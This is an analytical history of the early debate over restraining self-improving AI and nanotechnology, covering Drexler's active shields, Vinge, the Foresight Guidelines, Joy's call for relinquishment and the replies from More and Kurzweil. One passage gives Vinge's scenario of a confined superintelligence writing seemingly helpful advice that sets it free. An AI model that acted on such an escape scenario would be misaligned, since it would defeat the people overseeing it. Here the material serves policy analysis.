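# Restraining self-improving AI by law: the early Friendly AI debate over relinquishment, regulation and enforcement

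## Self-improving AI and the groups that first debated restraining it

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that can redesign itself. A machine of roughly human ability might therefore become far more capable with little human help. Since about 2000, people who take this prospect seriously have disagreed over whether governments should restrain it by law. Some have called for relinquishment, a decision not to develop the technology at all. Others have asked for regulation, in which an authority permits the technology but sets rules, checks compliance and punishes violations. Still others would leave the work to careful developers. Many of their arguments had already appeared between 1986 and 1999, in writing about nanotechnology as much as about AI, by a small circle of people whose names recur across the documents.

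### Recursive self-improvement, takeoff and Friendly AI

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the basic idea of self-improving AI in the 1960s, in a passage that Vernor Vinge quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process, in which each improvement makes the AI better at making the next, is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

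Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends on how quickly each improvement follows the last. Suppose a program needs a year to find its first improvement, and the improved version needs six months to find another of the same size, then three months, with the time halving at each step. However many steps follow, the total time never exceeds 2 years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If the first step takes a time T and each later step takes r times as long as the one before, the total is T/(1 − r), provided r is less than 1. If good ideas get harder to find at least as fast as the machine gets better at finding them, r is 1 or more and the sum has no limit. The machine still improves, but at a steady or slowing pace. Physical limits would stop any real machine well short of infinitely many steps, so in practice the outcome depends on how long r stays below 1.

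A seed AI is an AI designed from the start to improve itself. An ordinary chess program searches for good moves but cannot change how it searches. A seed AI that played chess could analyze why it lost, rewrite its search method, and then rewrite the part of itself that does the rewriting.

Writers on self-improving AI call a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability a takeoff. A hard takeoff lasts days or weeks, and a soft one lasts years or decades. The difference matters a great deal for legal control, because in a soft takeoff a parliament could notice the trend, hold hearings, pass an act and amend it if it failed. A hard takeoff could begin and end between two monthly meetings of a committee. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky told designers to plan for a takeoff of weeks or even hours, much as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more and heavier traffic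 than anyone expects. He also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, which is a stronger claim than the advice to plan for one and needs separate evidence.

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI that wants good outcomes for humans and keeps wanting them as it changes itself. In one of his examples, politicians on a planet fight over whether cars should drive on the left or the right, though both parties ultimately want fewer deaths. A Friendly AI in charge of the traffic would find out which side causes fewer accidents and send the cars there. If people then put it in charge of a whole solar system, it should act equally well, even though no programmer had listed the right answer for every case.

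In this debate, "imposed law" can mean either a rule that programmers build into the machine, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, or a statute or treaty that binds the people who build machines. A ban on self-modification without human approval could take either form. A built-in ban fails if the machine rewrites it or finds a way around it, while a statutory ban fails if a company or laboratory works in secret or in a country that never adopted it.

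### Drexler on suppression and active shields

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler examined the second kind of law in detail. He wrote mainly about nanotechnology, especially the assembler, a molecular machine that would build objects atom by atom. An assembler that could also copy itself would be a replicator, and releasing even one replicator of the wrong kind might cause a catastrophe. Drexler thought advanced AI was comparably dangerous, and he asked whether anyone could stop either technology.

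Drexler began with the mildest measures. Individual researchers could refuse to do the work, but others would carry on. Citizens could lobby for laws against it in a city, a country or an alliance. He argued that such a campaign can succeed only where the people hold power, so even complete success would give the lead to a more repressive state. He compared this to unilateral disarmament, except that an occupied population has some hope of resisting an enemy armed with nuclear weapons but none against one armed with replicators or advanced AI.

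He thought a verifiable worldwide ban was more promising but would probably still fail, for two reasons. First, it would be hard to define what to ban. Nuclear weapons require certain isotopes of rare metals, which negotiators can specify, but ordinary computing leads to AI in small, profitable steps with no natural stopping point. Second, it would be hard to inspect for violations. Reactors and missile systems are large, whereas replicators would be microscopic and AI software intangible. He asked who could be sure that some hacker in a basement was not close to a breakthrough.

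The remaining option was force. One power would have to conquer its nuclear-armed rivals and then watch the whole world without a lapse. It would also have to suppress its own research, and Drexler doubted that anyone could trust a conqueror to do that. Only universal policing on a totalitarian scale could hold back independent development indefinitely, and such policing by anything like a modern government would be "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease".

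Drexler proposed delaying the dangers of assemblers while building defences against them. The "leading force", his term for whoever first developed assemblers, could choose to release only limited ones that made approved products. Inventors could experiment in thumb-sized sealed laboratories whose contents would burn up if anyone tried to open them. The leading force could also destroy the records of how it made the first assemblers. Drexler thought these measures would only delay the dangers. For lasting protection he proposed "active shields", automated defences that would hunt down dangerous replicators as white blood cells attack bacteria. He also accepted political pressure, provided activists used it to postpone particular threats and did not try to halt research altogether.

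Drexler's case against a ban is stronger than his case for shields, which rests largely on analogy. Immune systems hold off viruses and police hold off criminals, so machines should be able to hold off other machines. But as Drexler noted, the two sides in each of those contests are similar in kind, whereas an AI that had just been through a hard takeoff would have no equals to check it. He also conceded that a dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can stop it, which is why he wanted the defenders to have a long head start. He expected that the leading force would probably use its military advantage to prevent anyone from catching up. His alternative to a worldwide enforcer therefore includes something very similar to one. He acknowledged that the new technologies would concentrate power more than anything in history, and he hoped that democratic institutions, with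 their checks and balances and open scrutiny, could control it.

### Vinge on whether anyone could prevent the Singularity

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He used the word Singularity for the point at which minds smarter than humans arise and humans can no longer predict the future. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

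He allowed that the Singularity might never come. Some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most of their colleagues believed. If so, the computers of 1992 fell short of the brain by as much as a factor of ten billion, and progress in hardware might level off before closing the gap. But he thought that if the Singularity could happen, it would, even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Forbidding such advances by law or custom, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

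This claim about incentives shows that somebody will always have a motive to break a ban or stay outside it, but not that they will have the means or avoid being caught. Vinge did not discuss inspection or penalties in the passage. Drexler's points about basements and intangible software supply the missing support, and Vinge's conclusion depends on something like them being true.

He applied the same reasoning to rules built into the machine. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous models. He also argued that locking the machine up would not work. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of their own time, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

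Vinge wrote that humans would start the process and could choose conditions that made a bad result less likely, though it might be hard to know which ones. He suggested giving more attention to intelligence amplification, the use of computers to extend human minds, with examples such as mixed human and computer teams in chess tournaments. He did not call for cuts to AI research funding.

### The Foresight Guidelines

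By the end of the 1990s some of these people were trying to write rules. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999. Drexler attended, along with the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, the law professor Glenn Reynolds and at least nine others. The workshop led to the *Foresight Guidelines*, which went through several drafts. Their authors were still debating whether they were ready for wide publication when Bill Joy's article against dangerous technologies appeared in the spring of 2000. Joy joined a review session that May, before version 3.7 came out, and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance.

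Many of the drafters' recommendations concerned engineering. They said that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment. Designers could ensure this by making the device depend on a broadcast signal or an artificial "vitamin" not found in nature, and they could also give it an expiry date. A replicator that carried its own blueprint should carry it in encrypted form, so that any copying error would scramble the whole blueprint and prevent the device from evolving. Replicating systems should also leave audit trails.

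The remaining requests in the Guidelines concerned conduct. Developers should share the means of molecular manufacturing only with responsible parties who had accepted the Guidelines, while finished products could circulate freely. Insurers might offer discounts to organisations that complied, and firms and governments that refused should be at a disadvantage in markets and in access to technology. The Guidelines called for legal liability and, where appropriate, criminal prosecution for deliberate or accidental misuse, but otherwise favoured "the minimum necessary legal environment". The precedent was the US National Institutes of Health's rules for recombinant DNA, under which privately funded biologists had kept submitting their experiments for review although nothing obliged them to.

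The drafters followed Drexler and Vinge on prohibition. They wrote that a ban that was 100 per cent effective might in theory avoid the risks, but one that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it, and they endorsed no treaty. The argument is strong where a single evader can do unlimited damage, as with a replicator. But it applies equally to voluntary guidelines, since people who would evade a ban would be unlikely to follow a code of conduct. The drafters could reply that a code, unlike a ban, lets responsible developers continue building defences. They also expected the Guidelines to become a legally enforceable framework in time, perhaps with laboratory certification, random inspections and stiff penalties. They admitted that such enforcement would be imperfect but thought it might still be better than the alternatives.

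Freitas and Merkle, who had helped draft the Guidelines, judged them considerably more restrictive than the principles to which some biotechnology companies subscribed. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), they also reported that the physicist Freeman Dyson found the Guidelines "a bit too cautious". Both expected governments everywhere to regulate replicators very tightly. Version 4 of the *Guidelines*, a later edition from Foresight Institute, went further and advised manufacturers to do without self-replicating machines, because ordinary factories of tiny tools would be simpler and safer. An AI developer could likewise leave out self-improvement, but by Vinge's reasoning a competitor would soon build an AI that had it.

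### The Extropians list, SIAI and SL4

Much of the early argument about AI took place by email. The Extropians list began in the early 1990s around the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation whose leading figure was the philosopher Max More. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Many members were libertarians, and More's early statement of Extropian principles included "spontaneous order", the idea that good arrangements arise from free dealings without central direction. Readers with that outlook were unlikely to welcome a world authority over research. But the case against a ban did not depend on libertarian premises, since Drexler had made it while trusting elected governments.

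In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. The discussion was open to anyone on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. One contributor to the *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* warned that the means of mass destruction were spreading to smaller groups and even individuals, and hoped for a Singularity because only rapid growth in wisdom could keep pace.

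Yudkowsky, who wrote on the Extropians list, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit corporation, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Creating Friendly AI*, which SIAI published in June 2001, opens with endorsements, including one from Drexler.

Yudkowsky also started SL4, a mailing list for people who already accepted that a Singularity was possible and wanted to discuss what to do about it. The name stands for "shock level 4", the top of his scale ranking ideas about the future by how startling they are. SL4 was running by 12 March 2000, when a member forwarded a *Washington Post* report on Joy's article, two days before the article was due on the web. One reply came from Greg A (2000), the chief executive of a small software company, who proposed to extend human control over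 the universe through successive generations of automation, and to restrain their growth just enough to keep humanity recognisably human.

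## Bill Joy's case for giving up dangerous technologies (2000)

Readers could not easily attribute Bill Joy's call for relinquishment to ignorance of computers. In the spring of 2000 he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker he had helped to found, and he had written much of Berkeley Unix, an operating system that helped to spread the internet. Karin (2000), who directed a supercomputing partnership, noted in a reply that Joy had also co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee.

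In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would soon become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage described humans gradually becoming so dependent on machines that they could no longer switch them off. Readers learned only on the next page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called the bombings murderous, but he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning and felt he had to answer it.

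### The argument step by step

Joy's article, the cover story of *Wired* magazine's April issue, mixes memoir, history and long quotations. Without them, his argument runs as follows.

1. Robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could all produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one engineered microbe or replicating machine can become many.
2. Nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons tended to require large programmes. The new technologies would need no large facilities or rare materials. Anyone with the right knowledge could use them, a prospect Joy called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".
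3. An individual or a small group could therefore do harm on a scale once reserved for states, whether on purpose or by accident.
4. Companies compete to develop these technologies because they are profitable, and nobody can recall an idea after it has spread. The decisive breakthrough might also come suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal had. People who waited for proof of the danger could lose their chance to act.
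5. Defences would arrive too late or be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the same troubles might follow those who went.
6. The only realistic course left is relinquishment, which Joy defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy gave no formula for the third step, but a simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose a million people know how to make a plague, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them releases it that year is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. If only a hundred people know how, the chance falls to about 0.01 per cent.

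This gives Joy an answer to the Foresight drafters' objection to a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective, because even an imperfect ban could be worth having. In the example, such a ban would leave a hundred people out of a million able to release the plague. They would probably be more dangerous than average, since they had defied the law, but even if each were a hundred times likelier to release it, the yearly risk would be about 1 per cent.

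The fifth step is much less secure. Joy compared defensive shields to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to stop Soviet missiles, and noted that the writer Arthur C. Clarke had called the idea of shielding the whole country nonsense. He had reread Drexler's *Engines of Creation* after more than ten years and found some of its safeguards naive. He wrote that nothing could prevent Drexler's active shield from developing an autoimmune disease and attacking the biosphere. But human immune systems sometimes attack the body too, and people are still far better off having them. Joy needed to show that a shield's failures would be about as bad as the attacks it prevented, but he only asserted it. He wrote only that similar difficulties applied to shields against robots and engineered diseases. Vaccines, however, had protected people from natural plagues without comparable side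 effects.

Joy also arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives, without fully considering ordinary regulation. In a footnote he cited David Forrest, who had considered making nanotechnology developers liable for any damage. No developer could pay for destroying the biosphere, so in theory strict liability should keep any of them from starting. That left government regulation, which Joy called "not a comforting thought". Yet he mentioned strict corporate liability as a deterrent at Stanford that April, and in May he suggested to the Foresight reviewers that developers carry insurance. Either measure might make firms more careful about accidents they could pay for, but would not deter anyone who wanted to cause a catastrophe.

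### What the argument says about AI

Joy had long thought intelligent machines were far off, because the software he knew was so fragile. In 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits built from single molecules had become practical. Joy had expected improvement in computer chips to slow around 2010, but now thought it could continue for another thirty years. By 2030 manufacturers might mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which amounts to a doubling every eighteen months. He thought this would be enough power to build an intelligent robot, and that a robot able to make "evolved copies of itself" would be only a small step further. He came no closer than this to discussing recursive self-improvement, and was more concerned with machines multiplying than with machines redesigning their own minds.

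Most of Joy's worries about AI did not depend on terrorists. He quoted Kaczynski, who imagined people gradually becoming dependent on machines, or a small elite keeping control of the machines and no longer needing anyone else. He also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans facing superior robots to the South American marsupials that northern mammals displaced after a land bridge joined the continents. Moravec thought competing robot industries could bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Joy himself had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable, without much success, and doubted that engineers would do better with a replacement for the human species.

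Self-replication and commercial pressure (steps 1 and 4) therefore concern AI as much as the other two fields. The knowledge-only weapon and the lone attacker (steps 2 and 3) are really about biology and nanotechnology. Joy's "major concern" about genetic engineering was a deliberate or accidental plague, and his main fear about nanotechnology was "gray goo", Drexler's replicators consuming the biosphere. By his own account, an intelligent robot would need far more computing power than was then available, and computing power is a physical resource, not just an idea. The arithmetic about a million potential attackers also fits AI badly. If a well-meaning laboratory could lose control of its machine, the danger would come from the most capable projects, and a ban that only reduced the number of amateurs would achieve little.

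In a letter to *Wired*, published in *Letters to the Editor*, a reader named Jim Davies disputed the emphasis on hardware. He wrote that much advanced AI research did not tax existing computers, and that progress was limited more by how well researchers understood intelligence. If he was right, Joy's date had little support, but inspectors would also have a harder job, because they can count computers more easily than they can detect an insight.

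Joy did not say which AI research people should give up. He did not oppose whole fields. For example, he thought golden rice, engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. But he wrote that his own work in computing might be producing tools for building humanity's replacement, and that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe his work made the world less safe. A rule based on that concern could cover almost any improvement in computing. Drexler had raised this problem of definition in 1986.

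### Weapons treaties as a precedent

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969. As Joy understood the reasoning, such weapons took enormous effort to create, but rogue nations and terrorists could then easily copy them, so the United States would be safer if it never developed them. Governments extended the policy through the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Joy hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons, or at least reducing them to a hundred, would build a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies.

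The reasoning about copying applies quite well to AI, since a government that funds the first dangerous system may also be funding the copies that others make. The reasoning fails, however, if being first brings a decisive and lasting advantage, as Drexler expected it would for his "leading force". Germ weapons offered the United States no such advantage, and it had nuclear weapons to fall back on.

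The biological treaty did not limit knowledge either. It bans weapons and any stocks of microbes or toxins that have no peaceful justification. Scientists kept studying anthrax and plague, and companies kept making vaccines. The treaty is a precedent for giving up particular uses of a science, which is less than Joy asks for in his conclusion.

The worst failure of the Biological Weapons Convention was in the Soviet Union, an original signatory that went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, deaths that officials blamed on tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992. All this was public knowledge by 2000, but Joy did not discuss it in the body of his article.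 He proposed "a verification regime similar to that for biological weapons", on an unprecedented scale, but the convention had no such regime. Diplomats were still negotiating one when he wrote, and their talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

Defenders of the analogy can point out that most countries never built germ weapons and that the Soviet stocks were never used in war. If the risk depends on the number of programmes, a treaty with one violator is better than no treaty. But the Soviet programme stayed officially secret for two decades even though it employed tens of thousands of people. A group writing software would be far easier to hide, and one successful violator might make the ban useless.

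The chemical treaty is a better model for Joy's purpose, because its inspectors can visit commercial plants to look for listed substances and for equipment that can make them in quantity. An inspector looking for forbidden AI research, however, would have to read programs and judge what they might become.

### How Joy hoped to enforce it

Joy thought nuclear technology had posed a simpler problem in 1945 than the new technologies did in 2000, because it divided reasonably well into civilian and military uses, and others could measure the radiation from atomic tests. Even so, nations had failed to control it. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, on which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer worked, had recommended handing nuclear weapons work to an international agency. Joy quoted the historian Richard Rhodes, who judged that this would have prevented a secret arms race without an armed world government.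 The resulting Baruch Plan went to the United Nations in June 1946 and never took effect. Rhodes blamed the sanctions that Bernard Baruch had insisted on adding, though he thought Stalin would almost certainly have refused anyway. The US Senate had also recently rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests.

Joy wrote that verifying relinquishment would be difficult but not unsolvable. Verification is harder when forbidden work closely resembles permitted work, as it would in these fields. Inspectors would therefore need access to computer networks as well as buildings. Companies would have to open their work to scrutiny, presumably in return for new protection of their intellectual property. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

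He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the atomic bomb, had already asked all scientists to stop creating and improving weapons of mass destruction. Whistleblowers could expose violations that inspectors could not find, since they know what their colleagues are working on. An oath would have less effect on someone who, like Kurzweil, believed the work benefited humanity.

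Joy's plan did not include a penalty for violators, a body to impose it or a way to deal with countries that stayed out. It relied on agreement. Joy wrote that if "we" could agree as a species on what we wanted, we could see what to relinquish. Yudkowsky later attacked his use of "we". Joy doubted that humanity had enough collective wisdom for the discussion, and he ended his article still searching for better answers.

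### The Stanford symposium

Joy defended his views at a public symposium at Stanford University on 1 April 2000, called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised and moderated it. The announcement, forwarded by Engelbart (2000) in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, listed the main speakers as Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms. The panellists were Ralph Merkle from the Foresight workshop, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, the astronomer Frank Drake and John Koza, who invented genetic programming.

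On the Extropians list, Ken Clements wrote that Hofstadter had admitted to stacking the panel by inviting nobody from the anti-technology movement, leaving Joy alone on that side. Mike Linksvayer, who had reported on the event to the list three days after it, disagreed. He replied that Hofstadter had left out people who think only a biological brain can be intelligent, and who need not oppose technology. Koza gave Joy some support. In Linksvayer's account, Joy argued that a few deranged people in basements could engineer a pathogen and doom everyone, and he put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 per cent. The range matches two opinions in Joy's article, the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least 30 per cent and Kurzweil's view that humanity had a better than even chance of surviving. Linksvayer thought many of Joy's concerns were valid but disliked his approach, calling it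 authoritarian.

Moravec gave the most direct reply, in a talk transcribed in organism.earth's *will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*. He said that knowledge of how to make dynamite had spread everywhere, and society had survived by developing something like an immune system against its misuse. If someone released an engineered disease, it might do considerable damage, but a thousand times as many people as had created it would work to defeat it. Dynamite is a weak comparison because each stick explodes only once, while Joy treated the new technologies differently solely because they could replicate themselves. Moravec's point about numbers is better, but it depends on whether the defenders have time to find a remedy before the disease has done most of its damage.

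Moravec used Joy's own premises to argue against his conclusion. Because people could develop the technologies on a small scale without special materials, he put the possibility of stopping them at "essentially zero". He added that companies had to adopt every small improvement or lose to competitors that did. The first point is a serious problem for Joy, because the features that would make a technology available to a madman would also make it hard for an inspector to detect. Relinquishment could avoid this problem only if it began early, while a project still needed scarce equipment or many skilled people, which is one reason Joy insisted that little time remained.

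Some of the exchanges were less careful. Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an attendee's account, describes an overflow crowd of 700 to 800, mostly unsympathetic to Joy. The attendee asked Merkle whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and Merkle avoided answering. Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all hardware and software development because it might cause harm, and the audience laughed. Less than half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that unrestrained development of everything was probably naive.

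### Readers' letters and Joy's later views

Outside the symposium, Brown and Duguid (2000), a research director at Xerox and a social scientist at Berkeley, agreed that everyone should listen to Joy. But they argued that, although he saw the technological juggernaut clearly, he overlooked the controls that societies already have. Others feared the controls more. Trei (2000), in *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, took the warning seriously but called the article "manna from heaven" for people who wanted tighter control over everyone else.

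*Wired* printed responses from 85 readers in its July issue. The Extropian who summarised them in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) had expected readers to attack Joy as the list had done, and was disappointed that most were favourable. Many at least thanked him for raising the subject. The novelist Bruce Sterling approved of a leading engineer having his moral crisis before the damage was done. Editors choose which letters to print, so the responses cannot show what *Wired* readers as a whole believed, and those who praised Joy's warning did not necessarily support a ban. In his letter, Kurzweil accepted relinquishment only for narrow, particularly dangerous uses. Vinge liked that distinction but added that relinquishment was probably bad if it required "nonrelinquished enforcement", meaning that the enforcers would have to keep the technology they denied to others. The Extropian poster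 predicted that every group hoping to coerce others would soon borrow Joy's word "relinquishment".

Joy later moved away from the campaign. In a 2011 oral history (Computer History Museum, 2022), he said he had written the article because utopian talk was hiding the threat of extreme events. He now described its subject as terrorism by a small number of individuals, and mentioned the attacks of September 2001 and the possibility of an engineered virus. He said his fears had not come true on a planetary scale, but that the nuclear accident in Japan that spring had shown him how hard it is to regain control of a technology. He still thought people were not being cautious enough. By then he was investing in clean energy because he had decided he could do more about climate change by working on solutions. He said he was "not very good at" policy work and found it depressing.

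He has since returned to computing as a subject. CSGE's *50 Years of Advancements*, a notice for a talk he gave to entrepreneurs at Berkeley, listed managing technology and the future of AI computing as topics. It also described him as an investor in and unpaid adviser to the company Nodra.AI.

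## How transhumanists answered Joy (2000–2005)

Transhumanists had looked forward to these technologies and discussed their dangers for more than a decade before Joy's article appeared. Max More and Ray Kurzweil wrote two of the fullest replies. Both accepted that self-replicating machines and superhuman AI could be dangerous, but rejected Joy's remedy.

### More's reply

More answered Joy on 7 May 2000, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He began by objecting that Joy had attended a Foresight conference in 1989 but showed no sign of knowing what Foresight or the Extropians had published about the risks. This was overstated, since Joy had reread Drexler and argued with him about active shields. More also made two careless mistakes. He wrote that Joy's worries began with a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec, but the philosopher John Searle, not Moravec,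 had been sitting with Joy in the hotel bar. He also complained that Joy never discussed Kurzweil's prospect of humans gradually merging with machines. Joy had, and he doubted that anyone "downloaded" into a machine would still be human.

More's better objection was that, in practice, six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised cures, wealth and military power. Governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, although these are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He expected partial compliance to be worse than none, because only the responsible would disarm. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and use them for defence.

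The nuclear example supports More's argument less than he supposed. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. When More wrote, about eight had them, and South Africa had built a few and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections and alliances had slowed the spread without stopping it. As with germ weapons, slowing the spread helps unless a single violator could destroy everything, so More's argument is strongest for the most extreme threats.

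Max More considered genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and "runaway" AI. He thought trying to prevent the development of AI was futile, but he wanted people to work on measures against rogue machines. He also proposed that humans absorb each advance through their organisations and through devices connected to their bodies, so that no separate race of machines would confront them. He called this "embrace and extend", a slogan borrowed from the software business. The plan depends on a slow takeoff. People could adopt new implants over several decades, but in a hard takeoff the machines would be far ahead before anyone had finished testing the first implant.

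### The cost of delaying cures

More also called relinquishment "ethically appalling" because illness and hunger were killing people whom the new technologies might save. He hoped these technologies would cure ageing too, and described ordinary death as the "serial extinction of humanity". Kurzweil similarly asked whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that society was cancelling their treatments because somebody might misuse the science.

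These appeals are strongest against a permanent ban, since a temporary one would delay the benefits rather than prevent them. About 55 million people died each year around 2000. If we assume, generously to More, that the technologies would eventually prevent every death, a ten-year delay would lead to roughly 550 million deaths, about 9 per cent of the six billion people then alive. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 9 percentage points. Joy reportedly put that chance at 30 to 50 per cent, so he could reasonably think the delay worthwhile. Someone who put it at 2 per cent could not reasonably think so if they counted only people already alive.

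Counting future generations makes delay far easier to justify. The transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

More did not accept that relinquishment would lower the risk, and he put its chance of success at practically zero. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which belief in God looks like a good bet only because Pascal chose the stakes. If a ban cannot work, it has only drawbacks, so More's moral case depends largely on his practical one. But he also wrote that even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value unfettered knowledge and progress. This claim is much harder to defend, because extinction would also end the search for knowledge,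 and he would be accepting the risk on behalf of billions of people who did not share his priorities.

### Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) took a position closer to Joy's. He wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against critics who thought the dangerous technologies were impossible. He and Joy disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broad an area of technology to give up.

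Kurzweil thought it untenable to renounce all modern technology, as Kaczynski wanted, or even to give up a whole field such as nanotechnology. He argued that engineers were making every kind of device smaller, and that this would lead to nanotechnology. He accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up particular dangerous devices or uses while keeping the rest of the field. His examples were the Foresight rule against replicators that can copy themselves in nature and a ban on replicators that carry their own copying instructions. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", a replicator would have to obtain those instructions from a secure central server.

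Kurzweil gave biological examples at a congressional hearing in April 2003 (House Committee on Science, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). He opposed both putting the genomes of the ten most dangerous pathogens on the internet and funding research on making common flu and cold viruses more destructive. Joy could agree with this, and in October 2005 the two men co-wrote a *New York Times* article criticising the US health department for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

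The examples suggest a rule of giving up anything that is extremely dangerous, specific enough to name, and unnecessary for most of the benefits. Max More also accepted fine-grained relinquishment, but only as a voluntary practice, and he expected less cautious developers to refuse it. Kurzweil wanted regulators to oversee the work and the police to use computer-assisted surveillance. He noted that intelligence agencies already scanned large numbers of telephone calls for particular words.

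None of these examples concerned AI, and a comparable one for AI is hard to find. A replicator can do its job without carrying its own blueprint, but the ability to improve itself makes a self-improving AI both dangerous and valuable.

Kurzweil's narrow ban would keep more of the benefits of research than a broad one, but it would give inspectors a harder job. A biologist who wants to make flu deadlier uses much the same equipment as one who is developing a vaccine, so an inspector would have to find out what each experiment is for. If a government closed the whole field, any working laboratory would be evidence of a violation.

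### Whether bans drive research underground

Kurzweil's main argument against broader bans was that they would push the work underground and give "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, a monopoly on deadly expertise.

This assumes that hidden research could keep advancing quickly, which Kurzweil's own theory of progress gives reason to doubt. In his evidence to the House Committee on Science, he wrote that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps people build the next, and because success attracts more investment. A secret group would lose much of both advantages. It could not recruit openly, order unusual equipment without attracting attention, publish its problems for others to solve, or fund itself by selling products. Makers of illegal drugs manage under similar conditions, but they mostly follow known recipes, whereas an assembler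 or a human-level AI still seemed to need decades of original research.

A government could still hide a large programme, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. A small group might succeed if scientists had already openly published most of the answers, which was Kurzweil's worry about engineered diseases. His argument is therefore stronger for biology than for nanotechnology or AI as they stood in 2000.

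Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, was more concerned about timing. She told the committee that a molecular manufacturing project begun in 2003 would have to be large, which would make it visible and fairly easy to monitor. As tools improved, development would become faster everywhere, including in places that were hard to watch. She thought the safest course might be a fast, well-funded project under close international observation, which could reach its goal in 10 to 15 years. But inspectors could also find and stop a large, visible project, so her point supports an early ban about as well as an early start.

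### Whether a ban requires a totalitarian state

Kurzweil added a political objection in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). He wrote that society could not give up nanotechnology without giving up essentially all technology, which would require a "Brave New World totalitarian scenario". Max More had already warned that coercive enforcement would turn Joy's fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress in these fields. He thought even that would probably fail, because the surviving underground work would favour destructive uses.

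Together with the argument about underground work, this argument creates a dilemma, in which a weak ban leaves the field to criminals and a ban strong enough to catch them requires a tyranny. The step from nanotechnology to all technology is doubtful. Engineers were making everything smaller, but a government could forbid self-copying assemblers and still permit smaller transistors. Kurzweil's own fine-grained rules draw a very similar distinction.

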